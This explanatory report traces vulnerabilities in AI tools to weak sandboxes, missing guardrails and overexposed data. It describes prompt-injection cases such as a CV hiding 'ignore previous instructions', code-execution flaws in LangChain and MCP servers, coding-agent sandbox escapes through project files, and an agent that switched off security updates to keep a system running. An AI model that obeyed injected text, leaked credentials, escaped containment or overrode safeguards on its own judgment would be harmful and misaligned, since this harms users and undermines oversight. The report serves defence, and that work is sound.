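# Root causes of vulnerabilities in AI tools: poor containment, missing guardrails and overexposed data

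## What is an AI tool, and what makes a flaw in one a vulnerability?

An AI tool is a product in which a language model reads data and a person or another program uses what the model writes, by showing it, storing it, running it as code or acting on it. Examples include a chatbot that answers questions from a company's manuals, an assistant that writes software and one that sorts email. Many newer products are agents, which work in a loop. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until it stops.

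Security flaws in AI tools often result from poor containment, missing guardrails or overexposed data. Containment limits what a running program can reach, whatever it tries to do. If those limits are weak, a bad script can access files and networks it shouldn't. A guardrail checks what the model writes before anyone uses it, or checks an action before it takes effect. Data is overexposed when the tool can read more than its task requires, or when outsiders can read such data through the tool.

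Computer scientists were already writing about these problems in the 1970s. AI tools add a language model, a component whose behaviour can change with any text it reads.

### The parts of an AI tool

The model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself.

The context is the text that goes into the model. It usually begins with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and any material the product has fetched for the task, such as a web page or an email thread. An agent's context also includes the results of its earlier actions. Some products keep notes from one session and load them into the next, a feature engineers call memory.

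When a task requires action, the model writes a tool call, a structured text request such as "read this file" or "run this command". An ordinary program, the harness, reads the request and carries it out. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the harness as the layer that manages prompts, access to tools and the flow from one step to the next. Because an agent's actions pass through the harness, it is also a natural place to log them and to refuse some of them, and nothing the model writes can override a refusal there.

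The harness needs credentials to act in other systems. Credentials are passwords, keys and tokens that those systems accept as proof of identity. An email assistant, for instance, may hold a token for its user's mailbox. The mail server responds to a request with a valid token, but it has no way to check whether the user, a mistake by the model or a stranger's text caused the request.

The connected data is the mailboxes, shared drives and databases that the credentials open. Many products connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that links models to outside data and services through connectors called servers. It is easy to connect too much. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the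 examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

A security judgement has to take in the whole assembly. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count even the monitoring and the human operators as parts of the system. They point out that one and the same piece of text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. (A sandbox is an isolated environment that enforces containment.)

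### Why a model can take data for an instruction

The context reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text. The developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email are all parts of that sequence, and the model processes them in the same way, by working out the most likely next token given everything so far. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

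Developers try to create a boundary between their instructions and outside material. They put markers around the material and train models to give the developer's words priority over anything in a document that looks like an order. This helps, but no mechanism inside the model enforces the boundary. The model only learns a tendency to respect it, and there may always be some wording that overcomes that tendency.

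The result is prompt injection, a term from 2022 for text within the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system and only wrote a document that the system would later read. Natanzi and Tang separate prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its own safety policies. An injected instruction may be one that no safety policy forbids, such as forwarding an email, which is an ordinary request when it comes from the mailbox's owner.

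The name "prompt injection" suggests a likeness to SQL injection, an attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets a visitor's text as a command. David C argues that the likeness is misleading because a language model has no equivalent place to separate commands from other text, and that prompt injection may well never go away as SQL injection largely has. The software around the model can still keep a stranger's text away from powerful functions, although how well this works depends on the defence. When judging a product's security, it is prudent to assume that some text will eventually redirect the model and to examine what could happen next.

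### Vulnerability, trigger, root cause and impact

Security people use "vulnerability" loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary, one of them as broad as "the inability to withstand adversity". A more useful one covers weaknesses that someone or something may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger", resulting in a security incident or a breach of the system's security policy. Natanzi and Tang define the term similarly for language-model systems, and they allow the weakness to lie in design, implementation, integration or operation.

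On this definition, many flaws are not vulnerabilities. A model that occasionally misunderstands an email has a flaw, which creates a vulnerability in the product around it if the misunderstanding can lead to harm that the owner's security policy is meant to prevent.

The harm a vulnerability can cause is its impact. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper, Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into the unauthorised release of information, its unauthorised modification, and the unauthorised denial of its use. These categories still work for AI tools. Someone reads what they should not, something changes that should not, or the rightful user loses access.

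The trigger is the event that sets the failure off. It may be an injected instruction, and it may equally be a mistake by the model with no attacker anywhere. NIST's *threat source* entry likewise covers both deliberate attack and a situation that "may accidentally trigger a vulnerability". (The word has another use in this field. ASD's ACSC and its partners call the conditions on which a designer tells an agent to act "triggers".)

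A root cause is the missing or faulty control that let the trigger cause harm. It can be identified by asking which control, if present and working, would have prevented the harm or kept it small.

There are two reasons to classify a model's susceptibility to prompt injection as part of the trigger rather than as a root cause, even though it arguably passes the test, since an immune model would also have stopped the harm in many cases. First, *Root Causes*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), defines a root cause as an underlying reason for an incident that identifies a correctable failure, and nobody can yet fully correct this one. Second, a model immune to strangers' instructions could still delete the same files by mistake. The entry adds that an incident typically has more than one root cause. This is also true of AI tools, since several absent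 controls may each pass the test.

### What older computer security contributes

Least privilege is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed for protecting information, and it applies directly to AI tools. It means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their example is the military rule of need-to-know. An assistant that answers questions about holiday entitlement needs the holiday policy. If it can also open the payroll file, it has more privilege than its job requires.

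Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Checking once and remembering the answer is quicker, but Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards proposals to do so because authority can change in the meantime. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a failure of this kind in an agent that handles customer support tickets. The organisation grants a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component and reaches account functions because the agent relies on stored authorisations when it should check each request afresh.

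The confinement problem comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, a program written by somebody else. If the service does its job badly, the wrong answers are evidence of that, but if it passes the data to its owner, there will generally be no sign. Lampson wanted to be able to run any program so that it could not leak data.

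Lampson judged total isolation, under which the program may call no other program, quite impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information out. The leaks the paper lists include files left where the program's owner can find them, a bill for the service whose figures encode a message, and the program's effect on the machine's speed. A workable rule has to let the program call software that the customer trusts and confine everything else it calls. An email assistant poses a similar problem. Its job is to send messages, so it can leak information in them without breaking any technical rule.

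Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself. Containment therefore suits AI tools, because it does not depend on predicting what the model will do.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it save them, the staff had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write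 there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

The customer didn't have permission to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the customer's behalf. Hardy concluded that the compiler was acting with authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. He also noticed that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone expanded the compiler's permissions.

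Tymshare first added a way for a program to state whose authority it was using. Hardy found this clumsy because some programs turned out to need more than two authorities. He preferred a capability, a token that both identifies a particular file and gives permission to use it. The customer would have to supply a token for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing records would have no token for them.

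An AI tool that follows a stranger's instruction with its user's credentials is also a confused deputy. The problem is worse than with Hardy's compiler because a language model has no reliable record of which sentence in its context led to which request. The compiler had separate reasons for each file it wrote, and a programmer could have made it declare them. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that designers should limit what it can do. David C also passes on a rule, from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

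### One email and three controls

In an invented example, a bookkeeper at a small furniture firm uses an assistant that reads her mailbox, drafts replies and can run scripts, mostly to add up figures in spreadsheets from suppliers. The firm has set it up carefully. Scripts run in a sandbox that contains a copy of one spreadsheet and has no network connection. The harness sends an email only after the bookkeeper has read the draft and pressed a button. For each reply, the assistant can open only the thread it is answering.

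An email arrives that appears to be from a timber merchant. Most of it is about a new price list, but one passage contains requests for the assistant to run an attached script, accept the new prices, and mention what the firm pays its other merchants. The model treats all three requests as instructions.

With the three controls in place, the injection still works on the model but does little harm. The script finds only one spreadsheet and has no way to send data out. The draft accepts the new prices but doesn't quote anyone else's, because the model never had them. The bookkeeper reads the draft, is puzzled by it and deletes it, so the firm loses a couple of minutes.

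If the tool had no sandbox but kept its other safeguards, the script would run on the bookkeeper's own computer with all her permissions. It could read the accounts, change them, or collect saved passwords and send them out over the network. Such outbound traffic is called egress, and it is the usual way data leaves a system. The approval button covers only email, so she would never be asked to approve what the script does. The limit on mail threads wouldn't help either, because the script would be reading the disk. Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that an injection with limited effect in a tight sandbox could lead to data theft or unauthorised changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

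If the firm restores the sandbox but drops the approval step, the script can't change any files, but the reply still goes out. The harm is that the firm has accepted a price rise in writing, from the bookkeeper's own address, without anyone there deciding to. No other merchant's prices have leaked, because the assistant could see only the one thread.

The case of missing access limits is less clear-cut. Here the sandbox and the approval step both work, but the assistant can search the whole mailbox, and its draft quotes what two other merchants charge. The bookkeeper deletes the sentence accepting the new prices. She leaves the figures in, because people often cite a competitor's price when they haggle and she can't tell from the draft that these came from a confidential thread. She then approves the draft. A more suspicious reader would have stopped it, so it is fair to blame the check as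 well, and Frontier Model Forum worries that people who click through approvals create an illusion of oversight. But the approval screen showed her only what would be sent, not where it had come from. If the assistant had been unable to open the other threads, keeping the figures confidential would not have depended on her noticing them.

In each of these versions, the test identifies the control that the firm left out. The answer is less simple when two are missing. Suppose the firm has neither the sandbox nor the approval step, and the sender wants the contents of the thread itself. The text can get out by email or through the script's network connection. Restoring only one control leaves the other route open, so neither passes the test by itself, and the root cause is the absence of both.

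The assistant can cause the same kinds of harm without a dishonest email. The bookkeeper might ask it to clear out duplicate invoices, and the model might write a script that treats any two invoices for the same amount as duplicates. In the sandbox the script would damage only a copy, but on her computer it would delete records the firm needs. The model might also confuse two customers with the same surname and address a reply to the wrong one, a mistake she could catch at the approval step. ASD's ACSC and its partners list misread intentions among the common risks of agents. They also give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they require a restart. The first benefit Saltzer and Schroeder claimed for least privilege, in 1975, was that it limits the damage from "an accident or error".

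## What goes wrong when an AI tool runs code with no isolation?

The bookkeeper's firm let its assistant run scripts because language models are unreliable at arithmetic. A model predicts text, so its answer to a long sum will look plausible but may be wrong. It can instead write a short script, which a computer runs to do the arithmetic. Scripts also let a tool draw a chart or sort a spreadsheet too long for the model to read.

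Agents that write software depend on running code even more, since they have to test what they write. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that only retrieve information from tools that change something, such as by writing a file or running a command. A coding agent needs both, and often works directly in a programmer's file system. Kim and colleagues name unauthorised code execution as one of the main risks there.

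### From a sentence to a running program

*Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a website that solves maths problems. A visitor types a problem in ordinary language, a model writes code to solve it, and the site runs the code and shows the result. Nobody reads the code before it runs, so a cleverly worded "problem" might get the model to write code that encrypts the site's database or returns its contents.

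The code a model writes is only text, and the danger begins when the site passes it to an interpreter, which executes code, or to a shell, which executes operating system commands.

By default, a new program gets the permissions of whatever started it. People usually want this, because the programs they start are meant to work on their files. On a laptop, model-written code therefore has all the user's permissions, as in the unsandboxed version of the bookkeeper's story. On a server, the code has the permissions of the web application, which may hold the database password and files from many customers. Python's exec function runs the code inside the application itself, where it can also read and change the application's memory.

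A sandbox takes effect at this last step. The model may still write a harmful script, and the interpreter will still run it, but the script can reach only what is inside the sandbox.

How much harm the code can do depends heavily on what the developer lets it reach. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant to test this. One of its agents ran Python code to draw charts of a customer's portfolio. The code ran in a container, a lightweight isolated environment, but such containers often share a folder with the host machine so that files can pass in and out. In one test that folder also held credentials, and an injected request made the code find them and send them out. In another, the code obtained an access token from the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies credentials to programs on the provider's machines. The code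 needed neither the credentials nor the token to draw charts. Unit 42 built the assistant twice, with two sets of development tools, and attributed most of the weaknesses to insecure design and configuration rather than to the choice of tools.

### LangChain's calculator and its program writer

LangChain is a framework of ready-made parts for building AI tools. In early 2023 one of those parts, LLMMathChain, answered maths questions by passing the model's output to Python's exec function. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that prompt injection could make the component run arbitrary code, and rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. The entry's title is the flaw's CVE number, a public identifier for a single vulnerability. If a developer had put the component behind a public chatbot, strangers could have run Python on the server.

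NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* reports that the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, found three LangChain plug-ins that an attacker could exploit through prompt injection.

The vulnerability database Safety lists a fix for LLMMathChain in LangChain 0.0.142. By July 2023 the component was using numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that arbitrary code could still run because numexpr's evaluation function relied on Python's eval, which is similar to exec, and did not clean its input properly. CIRCL's *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* (2023) lists the fixed versions as LangChain 0.0.308, which made numexpr optional, and numexpr 2.8.5.

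PALChain, another LangChain component, solved problems by having the model write a Python program, so its developers couldn't replace Python with a calculator. Instead, they added a check meant to block dangerous code. In October 2023 GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) reported that an attacker could get round this first fix because it did not prohibit imports, the statements that load other software into a Python program. The developers tightened the check, but Corgea's *LangChain Experimental vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* then described a way round the new version, using built-in Python features that the check had also missed. Safety lists one more flaw after that and calls the series of fixes incomplete.

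In the meantime, LangChain's maintainers had moved PALChain from the main library to a separate package for experimental components. This protected developers who didn't use it, but the later bypasses show that hostile code could still run in applications that did.

A list of forbidden code has to cover every way to reach a dangerous function, and Python has many. Limiting which files and network addresses the running program can reach doesn't require identifying all of those ways, although the limits can have faults too.

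### Eleven frameworks and 51 apps

LangChain was unusual mainly in its popularity. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) examined it and ten other frameworks in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running code of one's choice on someone else's machine over a network.) They started from functions that execute code, such as exec, and traced backwards through each framework to find which of the functions it offers developers lead to them. They then checked the results by hand.

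Liu and colleagues found 20 vulnerabilities in the frameworks they studied. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. The vulnerabilities arose because the frameworks used hazardous functions to run untrusted code from a model. Liu and colleagues call these root causes "straightforward and intuitive".

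Three of the 20 did not start with a prompt. Two were in Langflow, another framework for building AI tools. Its web endpoint for validating code and its function for loading saved files both had limits on what they would execute, but the limits were too weak. An attacker could exploit the first by sending it a request directly, and the second by giving the application a file to load.

Auto-GPT, an early agent, makes a useful comparison. Liu and colleagues traced two paths through it that ended in code execution, just as in the other frameworks, but they counted no vulnerability. Auto-GPT ran the code in a container, where it couldn't reach the host's data or use the host's privileges. (Other researchers had earlier found a way out of that container.)

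The second half of the study tested finished applications. Liu and colleagues collected 24 apps with public source code that used one of six functions they knew to be vulnerable. They found another 27 by searching app directories and social networks for products that sounded similar. They successfully attacked 17 of the 51 apps. Sixteen allowed remote code execution, and one let them send commands to its database. They could take full control of the server behind 14 of them and get administrator rights on four.

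The researchers looked for apps that were likely to have the problem, so the one-in-three figure does not show how common it was among AI tools. Of the 34 apps that withstood the attacks, 13 did not work properly, 10 could not run code, 3 restricted what a user could type, and 6 withstood them for reasons the researchers could not identify. Only two apps ran code and had protection against it. They used Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside a web browser, so the code ran on the visitor's own computer instead of the server.

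The models' instructions and safety training offered some resistance. A plain request was enough in seven of the 16 apps, but another seven required wording that got round these defences, and two required a way round restrictions on the code. Some frameworks were also accidentally harder to attack because they wrapped each question in a long template about things like data formats, and an attacker's short request tended to get lost in it. The researchers overcame these obstacles by adapting their wording.

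Few developers isolated the code, and Liu and colleagues concede that isolation has drawbacks. Conventional sandboxes are bulky for a small web app, and strict ones can break features. Starting a fresh container for each piece of code made Auto-GPT markedly less efficient, while Pyodide supports a limited number of libraries and can be very slow to load the first time. A developer running a free demonstration site might reasonably have decided that isolation was too much trouble.

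An app's other users are at risk as well as its developer. Liu and colleagues ran their own copies of vulnerable apps and used the access they had gained to rewrite an app's program files. The altered app could give other visitors false answers, or pass on the secret keys those visitors had entered to pay for their use of a model. The victims would have typed nothing unusual, and because the app still seemed to work normally, they would have no way of telling that an earlier visitor had changed it.

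### Commands that an MCP server completes

In a second group of cases, the developer writes the command and the model supplies only part of it. MCP servers often work like this.

OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025), a public notice of a security flaw, concerns a small MCP server with a tool for finding out which program is using a given network port. The server inserted the value it received for the port number into a line of text and passed the whole line to a shell. Shells treat certain characters as separators between commands, so a value containing them could let an attacker add a command. The advisory names prompt injection as one way to get a model to send such a value. It rates the flaw critical, at 9.3, and lists version 0.0.13 as the fix. It recommends using a different function that sets the command in advance and passes the value separately, so that nothing in the value can become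 a command.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) reports the same route, from prompt to tool to command, in another MCP deployment (GHSA-6f6r-m9pv-67jw). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54073* (2025) describes a third case, in a server that let models look up documentation for software packages. It too put unchecked input into a shell command. Although looking up documentation is a largely harmless task, an injected command ran with all the privileges of the server process.

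The coding mistake let the extra command run on these servers, and the lack of isolation left the rest of the machine exposed to it. Correcting the mistake closes only that route. A sandbox would not have stopped the command from running, but it could have contained the command, along with any let through by similar mistakes later.

Some servers also accept requests from anyone who can reach them. According to GitLab's *GHSA-v6wj-c83f-v46x* (2026), an MCP server with a tool for looking up internet domain names had a command-injection flaw, required no login and by default accepted connections on every network its machine belonged to. An attacker could therefore send it a malicious request directly, without having to trick a model.

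The *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* from OX Security, a security vendor, makes a much broader claim. It traces a set of command-injection flaws to a single root cause in the MCP development kit from Anthropic, the AI company behind the standard. In the first group of products it describes, a user could enter a command and the server would run it without checking it, in some cases without requiring a login. Even if a safer kit would have prevented this, the products' developers also left out a check that they were responsible for adding, so the claim of a single root cause seems too strong.

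### Which of these flaws need a model?

The domain-lookup server is an AI product, but its flaw has little to do with AI. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such cases from those that involve the model. They gathered 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components on the target list of Huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. Five researchers then read the records and reconstructed how each attack would work.

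Ma and colleagues judged 2,772 of the records to be unrelated to language models. The remaining 116 make up their dataset, LiLCVE. In 41 of these, which they call LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, an attack has to pass through the model. The other 75 are ordinary flaws in the software around a model.

One of the 41 is in Langroid, a framework for building agents. An attacker can induce its agent to write a malicious expression, which a data-analysis library then evaluates as code. By contrast, a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for running models, is classed as an ordinary one. A malicious model file can execute code while the library loads it, before the model generates any output.

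Of the 41 cases, 20 involved running code or expressions that the model wrote, making this the largest category. Seven more involved the model choosing a tool or filling in its inputs, as with the MCP servers, and the rest involved database queries and other uses of the model's output. Just over half of the 41 were rated critical. These numbers are small, and the true share may be somewhat higher because the researchers excluded cases where they lacked evidence that the model was involved. The dataset also covers only open-source software for which someone had offered a bounty.

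Ma and colleagues then tested whether AI coding agents could repair the flaws. A repair counted only if it blocked several variants of the attack and left the software's normal functions working. One of the stronger combinations, the OpenHands agent with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 15 of the 20 code-execution flaws but only two of the seven that involved tool choices or tool inputs. The researchers think this is probably because code execution usually happens at one obvious place in a program, which makes it easier to find where the repair is needed.

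### Are these just old bugs in new products?

There is good evidence that programmers have known about all of these problems for decades. Shifat and colleagues reviewed 295 security advisories that mentioned language-model components and found no new class of coding weakness. Most of the flaws fitted existing entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Ma and colleagues point out that in an earlier collection of 1,229 vulnerabilities from the language-model supply chain, only 11 required the model for an attack.

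The sceptic is largely right about the MCP servers. The developer wrote a command with a place for a value and forgot that someone might supply another command as that value. Keeping the value separate from the command solves the problem whether the value comes from a web form or a model, so it would be odd to blame the model.

LLMMathChain and PALChain are harder to describe in this way because the model wrote the entire program in response to a stranger's free text, rather than filling a gap in a command the developers had written. Running that program was the feature, and it has no trusted part to keep separate from the untrusted part. If a tool only needs to do arithmetic, its developer can switch to something that does only that. Otherwise, the tool has to run code that no developer wrote and probably nobody has read.

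Screening the requests is also difficult. Liu and colleagues observe that many differently worded prompts can lead a model to write the same code, so it is hard to recognise an attack from its wording. They add that the attacker no longer needs to know much about computer security, because an ordinary sentence may be enough.

The comparison with injection also doesn't cover cases with no attacker. When the bookkeeper's assistant wrote a script that mistook genuine invoices for duplicates, the request was legitimate and the code was valid, so a filter for hostile input would not have stopped the script.

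## Why do sandboxes around AI tools still fail?

Several of the best-known coding agents now run commands in a sandbox, but researchers kept finding ways out during 2026. The flaw was usually in how the agent exchanged files and messages with the outside world, which it must do to be useful, and rarely in the isolation mechanism itself.

### What each kind of sandbox separates

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the confined program shares with the rest of the machine. The most important shared part is often the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls each program's access to files, memory and the network.

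In the lightest kind of sandbox, the operating system limits what a single running program can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in this kind of sandbox on a user's own computer. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandboxed agent can read files, but it can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default. This sandbox adds little delay, but the agent shares a kernel with everything else on the computer and can read files unrelated to the project.

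In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine work but also told Claude Code to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Training the model to distrust strangers could not have helped much, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have worked.

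A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs. Ordinary containers still share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, reduces this risk with gVisor, which handles most of the program's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. A program in a container can also reach any folders and internal services that the developer connects to it, as in Unit 42's investment assistant.

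A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor separates it from the real computer. Cloud companies often use small virtual machines, which start quickly because they leave out most of the simulated hardware. Code inside them can still reach some of the cloud's own services. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* describes a 2025 finding by Sonrai Security about an Amazon service that runs code for agents. Code in the service's small virtual machines could obtain the credentials of the account role it ran under.

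A full virtual machine runs a complete operating system and takes longer to start. Anthropic chose one for the first version of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because it couldn't expect the typical user to judge whether a shell command was safe. The virtual machine had its own kernel, files and list of running programs. It shared the folder the user had selected and needed a network connection to reach the model.

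Remote execution moves the work to the provider's computers, which can use any of these sandboxes. Claude.ai runs its containers on Anthropic's servers and deletes their files after each session. Code there can't touch the user's computer, but that also means it can't work directly on the user's files. The provider also has to isolate its customers from one another.

### Why developers make exceptions

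A completely sealed sandbox is useless to a programmer because a coding agent has to edit the project's files and download packages, the ready-made software the project depends on. It may also need a database or a web service to test its code. Each of these requires an exception to the isolation, and each exception can let harm spread or data leak.

Some developers try to limit the risk by opening internet access only briefly. Vercel, a cloud-hosting company that sells a sandbox for untrusted code, suggests allowing full access while packages download, closing it before the untrusted code runs, and reopening it to send out results once the user has approved. This reduces the exposure, but packages can run their own code during installation, while the network is open.

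Anthropic made other exceptions for reliability. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and now runs only code inside. It also moved out the MCP servers that run on the user's computer, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, updates to the machine tended to break them, and some needed to work with local programs such as databases. Both changes put more software outside the virtual machine's containment. Anthropic judges that moving the loop had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits what the agent's code can reach. It treats the MCP servers as ordinary software that a user has chosen to install.

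Isolation can also interfere with other security measures. Companies often install software that watches their computers for signs of an attack, but it couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Developers who want an agent to run for hours without interruption have a practical reason to contain it well, even though other pressures favour weaker sandboxes. After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, the number of permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could work freely within the sandbox's limits.

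### Files that another program runs later

In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published seven findings about four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), these products were designed on the assumption that the agent could write inside the project folder and the sandbox would protect everything outside it.

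This boundary didn't hold because some files in a project folder contain instructions for other software, such as how to test the project or which copy of Python to use. A sandboxed agent could write such a file without breaking any rule, and a program outside the sandbox would later read it automatically and act on it with the user's full permissions.

That program is a confused deputy, because it uses the user's authority on behalf of the agent. As with Hardy's compiler, a later change made a safe arrangement unsafe. Programmers settled on the conventions for project files when people wrote those files and colleagues reviewed them, but now an agent that has just read a stranger's web page can write them too.

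Four of the seven findings fit this description. Three were in Cursor, where the Python extension, the Git version-control support and a feature that runs commands automatically at set moments acted on the agent's files. The fourth was in Antigravity, where the agent could write a configuration file of project tasks that a program outside the sandbox later ran.

The other three findings had different causes. Codex ran a Git command without asking because the command's name suggested it could only read, but certain options let it do more. Antigravity's Mac sandbox blocked a list of operations and allowed the rest, the same weakness that made PALChain's filter fail. In the last finding, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all let the agent reach Docker, a container management program that runs outside the sandbox with extensive privileges. The agent could use Docker to do things it couldn't do itself.

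Cursor's developers fixed the three flaws in Cursor, two of them in version 3.0.0. OpenAI fixed the Git command in Codex 0.95.0 and paid a reward for a high-severity report. Cohen and colleagues list the Docker problem as fixed too. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch them.

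Anthropic had a related problem in Claude Code. When a developer opened a project, the tool read the project's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so a command in the settings could run before the developer had agreed. Anthropic received three reports of this type of vulnerability between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the developer's answer before it processes the settings.

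Waiting helps when the hostile file arrives with the project, but not when the agent writes it later in a folder the user has already trusted. For the second case, Cohen and colleagues recommend that tools ask for approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program, and that they record whether the user, the project or the agent wrote each file. Pillar sells monitoring software of roughly this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. The patches are better evidence that most of the flaws were worth fixing than Pillar's own account is.

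### Host files inside the virtual machine

A virtual machine usually receives the user's files through a mount, which makes a folder on the real computer appear inside the virtual one. In the first version of Cowork, Anthropic mounted the folder the user had selected and one settings folder, and nothing else on the computer was visible inside the virtual machine.

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reported a much wider mount in the version of Cowork that runs locally on Macs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the virtual machine had a writable mount of the Mac's file system. Only root, the virtual machine's administrator account, was supposed to be able to use it, and the agent ran under a less powerful account. But a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let the agent become root. It could then read and change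 anything the Mac's user could, including saved cloud credentials. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 users were exposed.

Cowork ran its agent in a virtual machine, but the rest of the user's files were already available inside it. The only obstacle was a permission check by the same kernel that ran the agent's code. Users could reasonably assume that the virtual machine itself kept the agent away from those files. The difference matters because, of the six main isolation mechanisms that Anthropic's article on containment describes in Cowork, four depend on that kernel. The other two operate outside it and would still work if the agent became root.

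SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that Linux's developers fixed the flaw in mid-June, over a month before Accomplish AI went public with it, although the title calls it a zero-day, a term for flaws that have no fix yet. A fix to Linux protects a virtual machine only after somebody updates the copy inside it. An up-to-date kernel would have blocked this route, and so would a mount limited to the selected folder. The narrower mount is the more durable control because it would also limit the damage from the next kernel flaw.

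Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label companies generally use for reports they find useful but don't think require a fix. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, without mounting the user's Mac. The Next Web reports that people who run it locally are still exposed unless they tighten the configuration themselves, for example by restricting which files the virtual machine shares.

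### Traffic that the filter approves

An agent that can't reach the rest of the disk can still leak the data it is working on, so many sandboxes also filter outbound network traffic. The developer lists the internet domains the code may contact, and the filter blocks all others. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* calls this "a critical tool to prevent data exfiltration", meaning the unauthorised removal of data.

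In October 2026 AIR, an AI security startup, reported that data could leave Vercel's sandbox despite a filter that let code contact only approved servers. The filter was built on the assumption that the code's data could then reach only those servers, but an approved server may contact others. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that a weakness in the handling of digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity, could cause an approved server to pass data to an unapproved one. The traffic looked normal because the sandbox itself never contacted the unapproved server.

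Vercel had no patch when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October. AIR's co-founder, Niv Hoffman, said the company had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited it but could not rule that out.

Lampson's rule about calling only trusted software has the same problem, because that software must keep secrets as well as do its job. People usually approve an internet server because the code needs its service, and they have little idea what else the server will contact.

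Anthropic's filter for Cowork could not stop data from being stolen through an approved server. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, and an outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic then added a check inside the virtual machine that blocks any request without the session token issued to that machine. The company now treats approving a domain as permission to use everything the domain offers.

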